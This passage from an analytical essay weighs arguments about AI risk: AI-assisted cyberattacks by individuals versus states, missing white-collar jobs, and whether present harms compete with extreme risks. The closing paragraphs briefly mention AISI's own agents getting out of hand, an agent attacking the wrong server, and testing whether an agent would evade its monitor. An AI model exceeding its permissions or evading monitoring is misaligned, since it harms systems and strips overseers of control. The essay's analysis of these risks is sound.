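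This supports Schmelzer's basic point that the danger comes from people. The NCSC takes much the same view in its annual review (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). It says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. In the November post, the agency was also fairly reassuring about defence. It said that attackers are exploiting old weaknesses, that the tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, though it warned that future tools might be stealthier.

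It is less clear that rogue individuals are a graver risk than states. Artex, the tool that the NCSC singled out, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Schmelzer feared individuals more because they lack restraint, which is plausible, since governments have to worry about retaliation and a lone attacker may not. But the risk also depends on capability, and states have far more money, staff and patience.

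Cheap agents narrow that gap by letting one person do work that used to take a team. That makes Schmelzer's ranking more plausible in 2026 than in 2019, at least for attacks where skill was the main obstacle. But nobody in this exchange has counted attacks by type of attacker, and a count would not show which type could do the most damage.

### Jobs that never open

Schmelzer's claim about jobs is harder to judge, because "technology changes employment" is true of almost any outcome short of mass unemployment. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would predict, a shortfall of 4% to 5%. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall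 comes mostly from employers hiring fewer people, rather than from firings.

The researchers caution that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. This points more directly to AI, but it isn't conclusive, because technology companies use a lot of AI and also hired unusually heavily during the pandemic.

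Schmelzer still has the stronger position on the total number of jobs. In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) make a good case that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But they also estimate that about 11 million workers may have to leave declining occupations, and that only about one in seven could move into growing work with little or no retraining. Lagon illustrates Schmelzer's claim with the Industrial Revolution, which eliminated weaving jobs and created engineering jobs, but the new jobs mostly went to different people.

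The historical argument has the same gap here as it had with control. Displaced workers in the past could move to tasks that machines couldn't do. If AI comes to match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, it could do many of the new jobs too, and past recoveries would be a poor guide.

### Do present harms compete with extreme risks?

Someone who shares Schmelzer's priorities could argue that attention to superintelligence takes time away from helping people whom AI is already hurting, since regulators have limited staff and legislators pass few laws. An investigator can measure bias in a lending model, order a fix and check a year later whether it worked, but nobody can test a theory of human extinction this way. Talk of all-powerful AI may also benefit the companies that sell AI, because it makes their products sound impressive and draws attention away from what they do today.

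The case for taking extreme risk seriously starts from the fact that extinction can't be undone, whereas a bank can compensate applicants it has wronged. Torres accepts that superintelligence could turn out to be "an over-hyped risk" but still thinks the stakes call for caution. If AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, there could be little time between clear evidence of danger and the last chance to act, and a government that waited for the evidence would start too late. On this view, even a small probability justifies serious work now.

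Both arguments are sound within limits. There is real competition for money and staff, but less in the work itself. Explainability helps a rejected applicant challenge a decision and helps an engineer find out why an agent attacked the wrong server. When AISI rebuilt its controls after its own agents got out of hand, it had support from the NCSC, which usually protects organisations from human hackers.

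But the overlap is only partial. A bias audit can't show whether an agent would evade its monitor, and a company could follow all the advice in the Trustworthy AI series without ever running a test like AISI's. Someone has to pay for those tests separately, and a firm with no agents powerful enough to worry about has little reason to do so.
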